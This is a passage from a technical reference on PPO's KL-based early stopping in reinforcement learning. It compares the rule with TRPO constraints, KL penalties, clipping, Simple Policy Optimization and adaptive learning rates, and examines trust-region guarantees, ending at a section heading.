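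The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for updates of normal size. Schulman explains that both directions belong to a family of measures that have the same shape, up to scale, when two distributions are close. The two directions also have the same scale, so they differ only in third-order and higher terms.

KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old) differ greatly when one policy often does something that the other almost never does. A comment on the LessWrong post *Six and a Half Intuitions for KL Divergence* gives the example of a distribution with two peaks and another that covers only one of them. The KL is high if the two-peaked distribution comes first and low if it comes second. Similarly, a robot might start out passing an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If training makes it go left almost always, KL(old‖new) grows without limit as the probability of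 going right approaches zero, while KL(new‖old) never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

When the policy adopts a new action, KL(old‖new) is instead the smaller of the two divergences. In the example with the ratio of 200, it is 0.0196, while KL(new‖old) is 0.086. The standard rule therefore reacts more strongly when the policy stops taking an action it used to take than when it starts taking one it rarely took.

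### Dropout and stops before any learning

The KL estimate normally starts at zero because the old and new policies are identical before the first gradient step. This assumption fails with dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of a network's units each time the network runs. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) studied the effects of dropout on PPO policies in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*.

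With dropout, the agent chooses its action using one random selection of units, called a mask. During the update, the network processes the same state with another mask and gives the action a different probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is then no longer 1, even though no weight has changed, so the KL estimate can already be above the threshold at the first check. Hausknecht and Wagener found that this often triggered early stopping before any updates took place.

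Their measurements on untrained networks indicate how large the effect is. They took the most likely action under one dropout mask and recorded its log-probability under another. For a small ordinary network with continuous actions, the log-probability was −0.83 without dropout, −0.86 with a quarter of the units switched off and −0.90 with half. For a small GPT, the kind of network used in language models, it was −1.14 with a tenth switched off. If the masks shift only the mean of a Gaussian policy and not its spread, these drops equal the KL divergence between the two masked policies. The divergence would then be 0.03 for the ordinary network with a quarter of its units off, which is twice a threshold of 0.015, and 0.31 for the GPT with a tenth off, which is about 20 times that threshold.

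A better estimator wouldn't help, because the two masked policies really are different. Stable-Baselines3 runs the test before the first gradient step, so a stop at that point leaves the policy unchanged. The next batch then comes from the same policy and probably triggers the same stop.

Hausknecht and Wagener's remedy, consistent dropout, saves each mask during data collection and reuses it for the same sample during the update. Any change in the network's output then comes from a change in its weights. The theoretical justification treats the mask as part of the action, so the policy's probability becomes p(mask) × π(a|s, mask). The first factor doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels from the ratio, and the policy gradient remains unbiased. Saving the masks requires extra storage, though often less than the states or actions do.

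They compared the two kinds of dropout on three simulated robots and three Atari games, averaging three training runs. These are the robot scores, as a fraction of the score without dropout:

| Task | Units switched off | New masks for each update | Saved masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah | 25% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Half-cheetah | 50% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 10% | 1.08 | 1.04 |
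| Hopper | 25% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 50% | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 25% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

On Atari, the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. In Breakout with half the units off, new masks scored 0.53 and saved masks scored 0.28.

Hausknecht and Wagener turned off early stopping for the runs with new dropout masks, because it blocked learning, and left it on for the runs with saved masks. Some of the difference between the two sets of runs could therefore come from early stopping. They credit it with an effect on Atari, where the version with early stopping scored higher even without dropout.

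On half-cheetah, the GPT policies learned at every dropout level with saved dropout masks but never did better than random with new ones. Hausknecht and Wagener attribute the failure to how strongly dropout changes a GPT's outputs. But they list a target KL of 0.01 for both versions, so the stopping rule may have cancelled most of the updates the failing policies needed.

The same problem can arise in Stable-Baselines3, which turns dropout on for updates and, since release 1.2.0, turns it off when the policy makes predictions. The problem is easy to check for, because the KL estimate on the first minibatch of an iteration should be zero apart from rounding error. If it isn't, the network is behaving differently during the update than it did during data collection, and the KL estimate used for early stopping includes that difference along with any change from learning.

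## Stopping compared with constraints, penalties and clipping

Early stopping is one of several ways to keep the new policy near the old one. The table compares it with TRPO's constraint, the KL penalty and clipping.

| Method | What it measures | When it acts | Effect on the direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's constraint | mean KL over the batch | before TRPO accepts a new policy | turns the step towards changes that cost little KL |
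| KL penalty | mean KL over the samples in use | at every gradient step after the first | turns later steps towards changes that cost little KL |
| Clipping | each sample's ratio | once that ratio passes its limit in the favoured direction | removes that sample's pull from the gradient |
| Early stopping | estimated mean KL over a batch or minibatch | once, when the estimate passes the threshold | none |

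### TRPO's constraint and line search

TRPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate objective among those whose mean KL from the old policy is at most δ. For a neural network there is no exact formula for this policy, so Schulman and colleagues simplify the problem near the old policy. If x is the change in the parameters,

surrogate gain ≈ g·x

KL ≈ ½ xᵀFx

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate objective. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the KL changes with each parameter and each pair of parameters. The KL has no linear term because it reaches its minimum, zero, at the old policy.

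With these approximations, the best step points along F⁻¹g, known as the natural gradient, rather than along g itself. TRPO then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute g from the batch.
2. Approximate s = F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. Storing F itself would be impractical. For the 33,500-parameter policies that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games, it would have over a billion entries.
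3. Scale the step to the length √(2δ/sᵀFs), at which the approximate KL equals δ.
4. Measure the actual surrogate objective and KL at the proposed policy. Accept the policy if the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ. Otherwise shorten the step and measure again.

Step 4 is a backtracking line search. Suppose δ is 0.01, as in all of TRPO's original experiments, and the first proposal has a measured KL of 0.014. If each retry halves the step, the second proposal has a KL of about 0.0035, and TRPO accepts it if the surrogate has also improved. If no proposal passes, TRPO keeps the old policy (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

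KLE-Rollback, the early-stopping variant that restores an earlier policy, resembles this line search, except that it discards the excessive change entirely, while TRPO tries a smaller version of it.

TRPO's constraint adds computation and makes the method less flexible. Schulman and colleagues used ten conjugate-gradient iterations per update, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. They reduced the total to roughly one extra gradient computation by using only a tenth of the data for these iterations. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* still concludes that TRPO is computationally demanding, since the computation grows with the size of the policy and the batch. The PPO paper adds that TRPO is incompatible with dropout and with networks shared by the policy and critic. Early stopping adds almost no computation and works with shared networks.

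In one of the original TRPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the older natural gradient method, which uses the same step direction but sets the step length with a fixed coefficient instead of a KL limit. They tried several values of the coefficient and kept the best. The older method did well on the two easier control problems but, unlike TRPO, never learned to make a simulated hopper or walker move forward. On those two tasks, a good direction was not enough without control of the step length, which early stopping also controls.

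### The adaptive KL penalty

The penalty version of PPO maximizes the average of

r × A − β × KL

over the batch, where β sets the price of moving away from the old policy. The theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty of this kind. The difficulty is choosing β, because, as Schulman and colleagues explain in the PPO paper, no single value works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem.

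They therefore adjust β after each update, according to the measured KL:

- If the KL is below target/1.5, halve β.
- If the KL is above 1.5 × target, double β.
- Otherwise, leave β alone.

With a target of 0.01, β stays the same as long as the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015. A new β applies only to the next update, so PPO keeps a policy that has moved too far. Schulman and colleagues saw some updates with a KL far from the target, but they say that these were rare and that β adjusted quickly. Unlike early stopping, the adaptive penalty also responds to updates that are too small, by lowering β so that the next update is penalized less for moving the policy.

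The KL penalty has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because the gradient of the KL is zero at the old policy. Its effect grows as the policy moves away.

In the PPO paper's robotics comparison, the best clipping setting scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. The choice of setting mattered about as much as the choice of method. Clipping scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, while the adaptive penalty stayed between 0.68 and 0.74 over a tenfold range of KL targets. Clipping nevertheless became the standard version of PPO. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the heuristic tuning of β among the penalty's drawbacks.

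### Equal distance, unequal gain

Two updates can end at the same KL and improve the policy by very different amounts. Take a policy with two parameters and use TRPO's approximations, with

g = (1, 1)

F = diag(1, 100)

Both parameters raise the surrogate objective equally fast, but the KL is 100 times as sensitive to the second. The KL is limited to 0.01.

The constrained optimum lies in the direction F⁻¹g = (1, 0.01). The KL along this direction reaches 0.01 at x = (0.1407, 0.0014), where the surrogate objective has risen by 0.142.

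**Plain gradient ascent with a stop** follows g = (1, 1). The KL reaches 0.01 at x = (0.0141, 0.0141), where the surrogate objective has risen by only 0.028.

Both policies are equally far from the old one in KL, but the constrained step gains 0.142, five times as much as plain gradient ascent. In plain gradient ascent, the change in the sensitive parameter accounts for 99% of the KL but only half of the gain. Continuing in the same direction until the gain reached 0.142 would raise the KL to 0.255.

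The gap depends on how unequal the sensitivities are. If the KL were only four times as sensitive to one parameter as to the other, the constrained step would gain 1.25 times as much, and with equal sensitivities there would be no difference. The model also holds the gradient constant. In real training, the gain available from a sensitive parameter eventually runs out, and later updates concentrate on the others.

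Schulman and colleagues point out that plain gradient ascent follows the best direction under a limit on the Euclidean distance between parameter values, while the natural gradient is the best direction under a limit on the KL divergence between policies. Early stopping on the KL limits the distance between policies but still uses a direction suited to a limit on parameter distance.

PPO code normally uses Adam instead of plain gradient ascent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients. In the example the two gradients are equal, so without noise Adam would also move along (1, 1) and gain 0.028. But minibatch gradients are noisy, and the noise tends to be larger for parameters that affect the policy more. If noise dominates, Adam's divisors are roughly proportional to 1 and 10, the square roots of the diagonal entries of F. The average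 step then points along (1, 0.1), and the gain at a KL of 0.01 is 0.110, more than three quarters of the optimum.

Adam can only rescale each parameter separately. If the sensitive direction were an equal mixture of the two parameters, and the gradient were still split evenly between the sensitive and insensitive directions, both divisors would be equal and the gain would fall back to 0.028. How much less early stopping gains than TRPO therefore depends on the optimizer and on how the network's parameters interact.

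Making several passes helps penalized ascent in this model but not plain gradient ascent, whose steps all point the same way. With β = 7.1, the penalized objective has its maximum exactly at the constrained optimum. With a step size of 0.0014, plain ascent reaches the KL limit after 10 steps. Penalized ascent with the same step size stays below the limit throughout and has gained 0.135 after 300 steps, but after 10 steps it has gained only 0.015, about half as much as plain ascent. A penalty can therefore improve the direction of the update, but only if PPO takes enough steps.

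Clipping may similarly shift updates away from sensitive parameters over several passes. Changes in these parameters move the ratios fastest, so the samples that depend on them tend to reach the clipping limit first and stop contributing to the gradient. The gradient from the remaining samples would then mostly change other parameters. How well this works depends on which samples share which parameters, and the clipped objective doesn't guarantee it.

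### Why clipping alone does not bound the ratios

Clipping does not keep every ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, as researchers noticed soon after PPO appeared. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) credit this observation to a 2018 study by Ilyas and colleagues. In their own experiments, with ε = 0.2 and so an upper limit of 1.2, ratios rose above 4 on almost all tasks.

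Wang and colleagues also worked out when the other samples in a batch push a clipped sample's ratio further beyond the limit. Even a small step does this if the batch's average gradient points in a direction that makes that ratio more extreme. They checked this condition on a million samples and found that it held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum can also push the ratio further out, because the optimizer continues to apply gradients from before the sample reached its limit.

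Their second result is that the KL in a state can be infinite even if the ratio of the sampled action stays within its limits. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0 leaves the sampled ratio at exactly 1, but the KL is infinite because the third action now has zero probability. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection, that the probabilities of unsampled actions can drift without constraint.

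In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer that the infinite-KL result describes an extreme case with a single data point. A large batch contains many actions from similar states, and the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions equals twice the mean total variation. Keeping all the ratios near 1 in a large batch would therefore limit the typical size of an update. The infinite-KL result still rules out a guarantee for each state, and the large-batch argument helps only if clipping keeps the ratios near 1.

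Wang and colleagues proposed clipping when the KL in a state is too high, instead of basing clipping on the ratio. They also replaced the flat part of the objective with a slope that pushes the policy back. They report better performance and faster learning than standard PPO.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of PPO's behaviour comes from clipping. PPO programs contain many details outside the core algorithm, such as a decaying learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues removed these details and compared the resulting version with TRPO, measuring the mean KL between successive policies during training. According to *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026), they found that the details explain most of PPO's gain over TRPO and that clipping itself contributes little to performance. *KLip-PPO* also summarizes related work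 by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such additions, not the clipping term, keep the policy inside a trust region.

Sun and colleagues then measured how far the ratios moved on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They used a clipping range of 0.1, which performed best in that test, and reduced the learning rate linearly to zero. This range set nominal limits of 0.9 and 1.1, but the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.5. At the low end, the new policy was nearly 150 times less likely than the old one to take the recorded action. The ratios spread further with more passes over each batch.

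Sun and colleagues prove that if every ratio in every state is between M₁ and M₂, the largest total variation is at most the smaller of 1/M₁ − 1 and M₂ − 1. For the Ant ratios, this limit is about 3.5, which is useless because total variation can never exceed 1. However, these ratios are extremes, and a few extreme ratios can occur even when the average change is small.

Early stopping doesn't limit individual ratios either. A sample with a ratio of 0.007 has a k3 value of about 4. In a Stable-Baselines3 minibatch of 64, that sample adds 0.06 to the average, enough to exceed a threshold of 0.015. In a Spinning Up batch of 4,000, it adds only 0.001. Even so, when Sun and colleagues added KL stopping at 0.01 to clipping, the ratios stayed well bounded on all four tasks where they compared ratios. Their own method drops clipping and stops based on the average of |r − 1| instead of the KL.

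Unlike clipping, early stopping ends all policy updates on the current batch, including useful updates from samples whose action probabilities haven't changed much. Spinning Up uses both, so clipping first restrains individual samples, and early stopping then limits how much changes to the shared network shift the policy across the whole batch.

### Clipping rewritten as a KL term

Colletti and Holzinger show that the clipped objective has the same gradient as an objective with a KL term, provided the term's coefficient β can differ from sample to sample. Most comparisons, however, treat clipping and KL penalties as separate methods.

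The derivation is short. For one sample, the gradient of r × A is r × A × ∇log π, where π is the new policy's probability of the sampled action. The sampled KL term −β × (log π_old − log π) adds β × ∇log π, so the total is

(r × A + β) × ∇log π

Setting β to zero leaves the gradient unchanged, and setting it to −r × A makes the gradient zero. PPO's clipping is equivalent to setting β to −r × A for the samples whose gradients clipping would zero out, and to zero for all others. The program recalculates β at each step and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

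This is a KL penalty only in a loose sense. An ordinary penalty has a positive β and pulls the new policy back towards the old one. Here β is negative whenever a clipped sample has a positive advantage, so on its own the term would make the sampled action less likely and increase that sample's estimate of the KL. The term cancels the sample's contribution to the gradient, as clipping does, but doesn't pull the policy back, so the ratio can drift as freely as it does under clipping.

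The identity is more useful for explaining why an ordinary penalty can do worse. A penalty uses one β for all samples. If β is large enough to restrain the few samples with extreme ratios, it also holds back the many whose ratios have barely changed. Colletti and Holzinger compared the methods over five runs per task, with these results (mean final return ± standard deviation):

| Task | Clipping | Fixed β | Adaptive β |
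|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |
| Half-cheetah | 1955 ± 312 | 2111 ± 1066 | 2207 ± 1117 |
| Hopper | 2598 ± 278 | 2616 ± 208 | 2236 ± 365 |
| Walker2d | 3717 ± 425 | 3995 ± 402 | 3639 ± 374 |

The per-sample version had exactly the same returns as clipping on every task, as the algebra implies. The ordinary penalties performed about as well as clipping on three tasks but failed badly on Ant. Tuning may partly explain that failure, because Colletti and Holzinger chose the settings on HalfCheetah, Hopper and a simple pole-balancing task, not on Ant or Humanoid. They also cite a 2020 study by Hsu and colleagues in which a KL penalty did at least as well as clipping outside the usual robot benchmarks.

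Early stopping, like the ordinary KL penalty, uses a single number for the whole batch. It doesn't weaken the gradients of samples whose action probabilities have changed little, but when the KL limit is reached, it ends training on those samples along with the rest of the batch.

### Simple Policy Optimization

Xie and colleagues argue that clipping fails because a sample beyond its limit has no gradient to bring it back. Their method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty on the ratio:

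r × A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, this term is highest at r = 1+ε, and for a negative one at r = 1−ε. Clipping has the same limits, but here the gradient changes sign at them instead of becoming zero. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, a sample at r = 1.5 has a slope of −1.5 with respect to r, so it pulls the ratio back. Under clipping, its slope is zero. Other samples can still push a ratio beyond its limit in SPO, but they have to overcome an opposing gradient that grows with the distance from the limit.

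Xie and colleagues tested PPO and SPO on six simulated robotics tasks, with five runs each, and recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With three-layer policy networks, PPO's largest average was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks and above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it was above 100 on all six. SPO's largest average never exceeded 0.2.

The very large values for PPO show that something went wrong, but they don't measure how far the policy moved. The true average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies, so it can't exceed 2. A batch average in the thousands must come from a few recorded actions with extremely large ratios.

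Better control of the ratios didn't always bring higher returns. With three-layer networks, PPO had the higher average return on three tasks and SPO on the other three. With seven layers, SPO did better on all six, often by a wide margin. A restoring force seems to help most with deep networks, where clipping completely failed to control the ratios.

An earlier draft of *Simple Policy Optimization* claimed that neither KL penalties nor early stopping had effectively constrained the KL. The draft's own Atari experiment contradicts the claim about early stopping, because PPO with a KL stop at a threshold of 0.02 kept the KL low. The version that Xie and colleagues published in 2025 makes a milder criticism, describing early stopping and adaptive learning rates as extra tuning that artificially prevents a collapse caused by clipping. This criticism is about needing a second mechanism and doesn't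 address how well that mechanism works.

Other researchers have since adopted the quadratic penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to train language models, and *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it in a planning method for control. Both cite clipping's lack of a restoring gradient as the reason for replacing it.

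### Adapting the learning rate to the KL

A program can change the size of the gradient steps instead of limiting their number. It measures the KL after an update, lowers the learning rate if the KL is too high and raises it if the KL is too low. The PPO paper used this method for one of its baselines, a simple policy-gradient algorithm whose Adam step size followed a rule similar to the one for β.

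Adapting the learning rate is common in robot training. Xie and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2022 paper in which Rudin and colleagues used massively parallel simulation to train robots to walk in minutes. Xie and colleagues accept that the approach makes PPO more stable.

The learning rate can oscillate if each adjustment is too large. If the steps in an update all point roughly the same way, halving the learning rate halves the distance the policy moves and so quarters the KL. Suppose the target is 0.01, and the rule halves the learning rate when the KL is above 0.015 and doubles it when the KL is below 0.0067. An update with a KL of 0.02 would then be followed by one with 0.005, then another with 0.02, and the learning rate would keep alternating. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 or less avoids this, because the KL then changes by a factor of at most 1.5² =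 2.25, which is the ratio between the two limits.

An adaptive learning rate multiplies the whole step by one number, so, like early stopping, it doesn't change the direction of each step. In the two-parameter example, plain gradient ascent would still gain only 0.028 at a KL of 0.01. With a suitable learning rate, however, PPO can complete all its passes over the data and still end near the target KL, whereas early stopping may cancel most of them. An adaptive learning rate can also speed up training when the updates are too small.

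If the program adjusts the learning rate only between batches, a sudden large update goes ahead in full, and the learning rate changes only for the next batch. Early stopping can cut such an update short. The two methods also work together. If the learning rate is too high, early stopping limits the damage in the current iteration, and the learning-rate rule responds to the high KL by lowering the rate for the next. This requires the rule to respond at or below the KL at which updates stop. If it responds only at much higher values, early stopping will keep the KL from reaching them, so the learning rate will stay too high and PPO will keep skipping most of its gradient steps.

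## Whether the rule keeps each update inside a trust region

Researchers often describe target-KL early stopping as a way to enforce a trust region. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023), a paper on training one policy to control robots with different bodies, notes that clipping alone cannot guarantee a trust region and presents early stopping as the solution. It also treats the stopping threshold as a measure of the region's size. Dossa lists "Strong Enforcement of Trust Region" among the rule's benefits, but adds that KLE-Stop only keeps the policy close to the region, while KLE-Rollback keeps it inside.

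For early stopping to provide a trust region with the improvement guarantee behind TRPO, four premises would have to hold:

1. The updates end before the KL crosses the limit.
2. A small average KL means a small change in every state.
3. The usual targets are small enough for the guarantee to apply.
4. The estimate from the batch stands for the true KL.

None of them holds as stated. TRPO itself satisfies only the first.

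### The step that crosses the limit

KLE-Stop does not guarantee that each update stays inside a trust region, because the test can detect a violation only after a gradient step has crossed the threshold. The size of the overshoot depends on how far the policy moves between tests.

Suppose that all the steps point the same way and that each covers a fraction f of the distance from the old policy to the KL threshold. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if f is at most 1, the final KL is at most about (1 + f)² times the threshold. Steps of 1% overshoot the threshold by at most about 2%, and steps of 10% by at most about 21%. The rule never blocks the first step, so a first step that covers three times the distance takes the KL to about nine times the threshold.

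With plain gradient steps, f is proportional to the learning rate. It also depends on the curvature of the KL, which TRPO's matrix F describes. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy by m gives a KL of m²/(2σ²), where σ is the policy's standard deviation. A shift of 0.02 therefore gives a KL of 0.0002 when σ is 1 and 0.02 when σ is 0.1. As a policy becomes less random during training, a shift that once kept the KL well below a threshold of 0.015 can exceed it in one step.

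Testing less often also increases the overshoot. With steps of 1%, testing after every step stops the updates after 101 steps, when the KL is 1.02 times the threshold. Testing only after each pass of 32 steps lets the updates continue at 96 steps and stops them at 128, when the KL is 1.64 times the threshold.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* explains that clipping doesn't affect the first step because all the ratios start at 1. The size of that step depends on the optimizer and the steepness of the surrogate objective. It can in principle end arbitrarily far outside the trust region, but a low learning rate usually prevents this. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping kept the mean KL within a trust region on all eight tasks tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and attributes this to the small learning rate.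 The tuned learning rates in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* fit this explanation, since they were five to seven and a half times lower for PPO without clipping than for standard PPO.

KLE-Rollback removes the overshoot, at least as measured. A user who knows the approximate step size can get a similar result by lowering the threshold. For example, with steps of 10%, a threshold of 0.0124 keeps the KL below 0.015 without discarding any steps. Neither remedy affects the other three premises.

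### Small on average, large in some states

A limit of 0.015 on the mean KL allows an update with a KL of 0.01 in every state. It also allows one with a KL of 1 in 1% of states and 0 in the rest, because the mean is still 0.01. If the old policy chooses between two actions at 50:50, the first update shifts the probabilities to 57:43 in every state, while the second shifts them to 96.5:3.5 in 1% of states and leaves the rest unchanged.

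How much this matters in theory depends on the bound. TRPO's penalty grows with the square of the largest total variation in any state. That maximum is 0.07 for the even change and 0.46 for the concentrated one, so the concentrated change has a penalty 44 times as large.

The bound that Achiam and colleagues proved gives the opposite ranking. It penalizes the average total variation multiplied by the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. The concentrated change has an average total variation of 0.0046, a fifteenth of the even change's. Its largest expected advantage could be 6.6 times as big, but the product would still be less than half the even change's. So a drastic change in rarely visited states needn't be worse than a slight change everywhere.

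This gives the average KL a better theoretical basis than the counterexample suggests, but the batch doesn't show how large the KL is in the worst state. If visits are independent, a state that the old policy visits once in 10,000 steps has about an 81% chance of being absent from a batch of 2,048. When it is absent, training on other states can change the policy there without affecting the KL estimate. The estimate reflects changes in familiar states that would lead the agent to unfamiliar ones, but not changes in how the agent would act once it reached them.

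The number of samples used in each test affects which changes it catches. For the concentrated change, the k3 estimate exceeds 0.015 about 27% of the time with a minibatch of 64, but only about 1% of the time with a batch of 4,000. Testing a minibatch of 64 before every step would therefore probably stop the updates soon. Stable-Baselines3's small minibatches give some accidental protection against concentrated changes that Spinning Up's more accurate estimate does not provide.

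Trivedi and Bhandari (2026) also argue in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that average KL doesn't directly prevent rare, very large probability ratios, which can destabilize training. They instead constrain the overlap between the two policies, measured by the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and report better robustness and overall performance.

*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), on training language models, suggests monitoring how much the log-ratios vary, arguing that high variability indicates large changes in certain states even when the average KL is small. However, log-ratios also vary between actions within a state. In the two-action example, their standard deviation is 0.14 for the even change and only 0.19 for the concentrated one. When the KL in each state has a simple formula, logging the largest per-state KL in the batch would be a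 more direct check.

In Schulman and colleagues' TRPO experiments, constraining the average KL performed similarly to constraining the maximum, which is some evidence that the choice matters little in practice.

### What the guarantee gives at a KL of 0.01

Suppose the KL is 0.01 in every state, so its average and maximum are equal. With γ = 0.99, TRPO's bound is then as follows, where ξ is again the largest absolute advantage of any action.

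- By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation α in any state is at most √(0.01/2) = 0.0707.
- The penalty is 4ξγα²/(1−γ)², which can be as large as 39,600 × 0.005 × ξ = 198ξ.
- The new policy's expected advantage in any state is at most 2αξ = 0.141ξ. Dividing by 1−γ gives the most that the surrogate objective can contribute, 14.1ξ.

With a penalty of 198ξ, TRPO's bound therefore allows the return to fall by 184ξ even if the surrogate gain is as large as possible. At this KL, the size of the policy change alone gives a much tighter limit. The new policy's expected advantage is at least −0.141ξ in every state, so the return cannot fall by more than 14.1ξ.

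Improvement is guaranteed only if the penalty is smaller than the gain. This requires α to be below (1−γ)/(2γ), which is 0.00505 for γ = 0.99 and corresponds to a KL of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| KL in every state | Largest surrogate gain | Penalty | Best guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 17.3ξ | 297ξ | −280ξ |
| 0.01 | 14.1ξ | 198ξ | −184ξ |
| 0.001 | 4.5ξ | 19.8ξ | −15.3ξ |
| 0.000051 | 1.0ξ | 1.0ξ | 0 |
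| 0.000013 | 0.51ξ | 0.26ξ | +0.25ξ |

The last row gives the guarantee's best case across all KL values. Even the break-even KL corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to only about 50.5:49.5. A target of 0.01 is roughly 200 times the break-even KL and would fall within the guarantee only if γ were below about 0.88, a horizon of about eight steps.

The bound, however, describes a worst case. It assumes that whenever the two policies choose differently, the agent may end up in states where the new policy does as badly as possible for the rest of the horizon. In most tasks, such disagreements do less harm. In the two-state task from the start of this reference, the KL in state A reaches 0.015 when the update is about 3% of the way to the new policy, while the true return keeps rising until 25%. Early stopping would end that update safely, whether or not the theorem guarantees it.

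TRPO users also set KL limits far above the break-even value. The tuned limits in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* were 0.04 for Walker2d, 0.07 for Humanoid and 0.13 for Hopper, all with γ = 0.99, which is about 800 to 2,500 times that value. Schulman and colleagues nevertheless report that TRPO tends to improve the policy steadily, and Achiam and colleagues say that trust-region steps usually do.

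In practice, the rule relies on the weaker assumption that the surrogate objective is usually a good enough guide over the distances that common targets allow. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how well the surrogate predicts the true return on simulated robots by moving the policy along the direction of an update and comparing the two. Early in training, the surrogate and the return roughly agreed. Later, with the usual batches of about 2,000 environment steps, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data, the two agreed much more closely for TRPO, but for PPO the researchers still repeatedly found update steps that lowered the return.

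A KL limit can only reduce the damage from a step in the wrong direction, not correct the direction. That may still be useful, since the next batch gives PPO a chance to recover. The agents Ilyas and colleagues studied improved over training as a whole despite these poor steps.

### The batch estimate and the true KL

The batch estimate can differ from the true KL because of sampling noise and because PPO trains the new policy on the same samples. This matters for the convergence proof in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The proof requires the mean KL over all the states the old policy would visit, not only those in the batch, to stay within a budget κ throughout the iteration. The paper points out that an empirical KL check alone doesn't establish this.

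They then give a test that does. Before each gradient step, the program checks whether

G × (d + η × M) ≤ κ

and stops if the inequality fails. Here d is the distance between the parameters of the old and new policies, and η is the learning rate. M is an upper limit on the length of any gradient the program could use, and G is an upper limit on how fast the log-probability of any action changes as the parameters move.

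Moving the parameters by a distance d changes any log-probability by at most G × d, so the KL in any state is also at most G × d. The next step can add at most η × M to d. If the test passes, the current policy and the next one are both within the budget, whichever minibatch the program draws.

This test makes three of the four premises hold. It leaves room for the next step, so the update doesn't overshoot. It limits the KL in every state, including those absent from the batch. It uses known limits and the parameters instead of a KL estimate, so sampling error doesn't affect it. It doesn't change the size of the budget, which would still have to be tiny for TRPO's guarantee to apply.

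The decision to stop must come before the next minibatch is drawn, a condition that Su and colleagues call predictability. Their proof relies on the random errors in the minibatch gradients averaging to zero. If the decision depended on the minibatch itself, some minibatches could be used more often than others, and the errors might no longer average to zero. For the same reason, the result doesn't cover a rollback that rejects a step after inspecting its gradient.

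Su and colleagues allow an ordinary KL check alongside theirs, provided that it uses the stored batch and runs before the next minibatch is drawn, because such a check can only end the updates sooner. The whole-batch test in Spinning Up's PyTorch version meets these conditions, but Stable-Baselines3's test does not, because it measures the KL on the minibatch that the next step would use.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The KL test requires valid values for G and M. To obtain M, Su and colleagues assume that the advantages are bounded and that every policy gives each relevant action at least a minimum probability. Their analysis also assumes plain gradient steps, not Adam, and advantages without the normalization that PPO code usually applies. The convergence theorem adds conditions on the critic, including that it can represent the true values exactly. They say that their guarantees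 don't cover unrestricted neural PPO.

The test is also very conservative, because it assumes the KL grows in proportion to the distance d, but for small changes the KL grows with the square of d. In a two-action example from the same analysis, G and M are both 1 and the KL is at most d²/3. With a KL budget of 0.01, the general test would stop the updates before d exceeds 0.01, where the KL is at most about 0.00003. The budget itself would allow a distance of at least 0.17.

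Frequent stopping weakens the convergence bound too. The part of the error due to finite batches is multiplied by the ratio of the maximum number of steps to the average number taken. If a program stopped after 107 of 320 steps on average, that part would roughly triple.

Even without early stopping, the constants are far from practical. For the two-action example, Su and colleagues calculate that it takes 5 × 10¹¹ episodes and a KL budget of about 10⁻⁸ to guarantee that the average squared gradient of the return is below 0.0021, though it can never exceed 0.0023.

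*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* compared the mean KL on the training data with the mean KL on separate trajectories for TRPO and PPO. On Humanoid, with 2,048 steps per iteration and small networks, the two were nearly identical. A whole-batch average can therefore be accurate in a setting like this. Its main limitation is that it doesn't guarantee the update is inside the trust region.

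### What "implicit trust region" can mean

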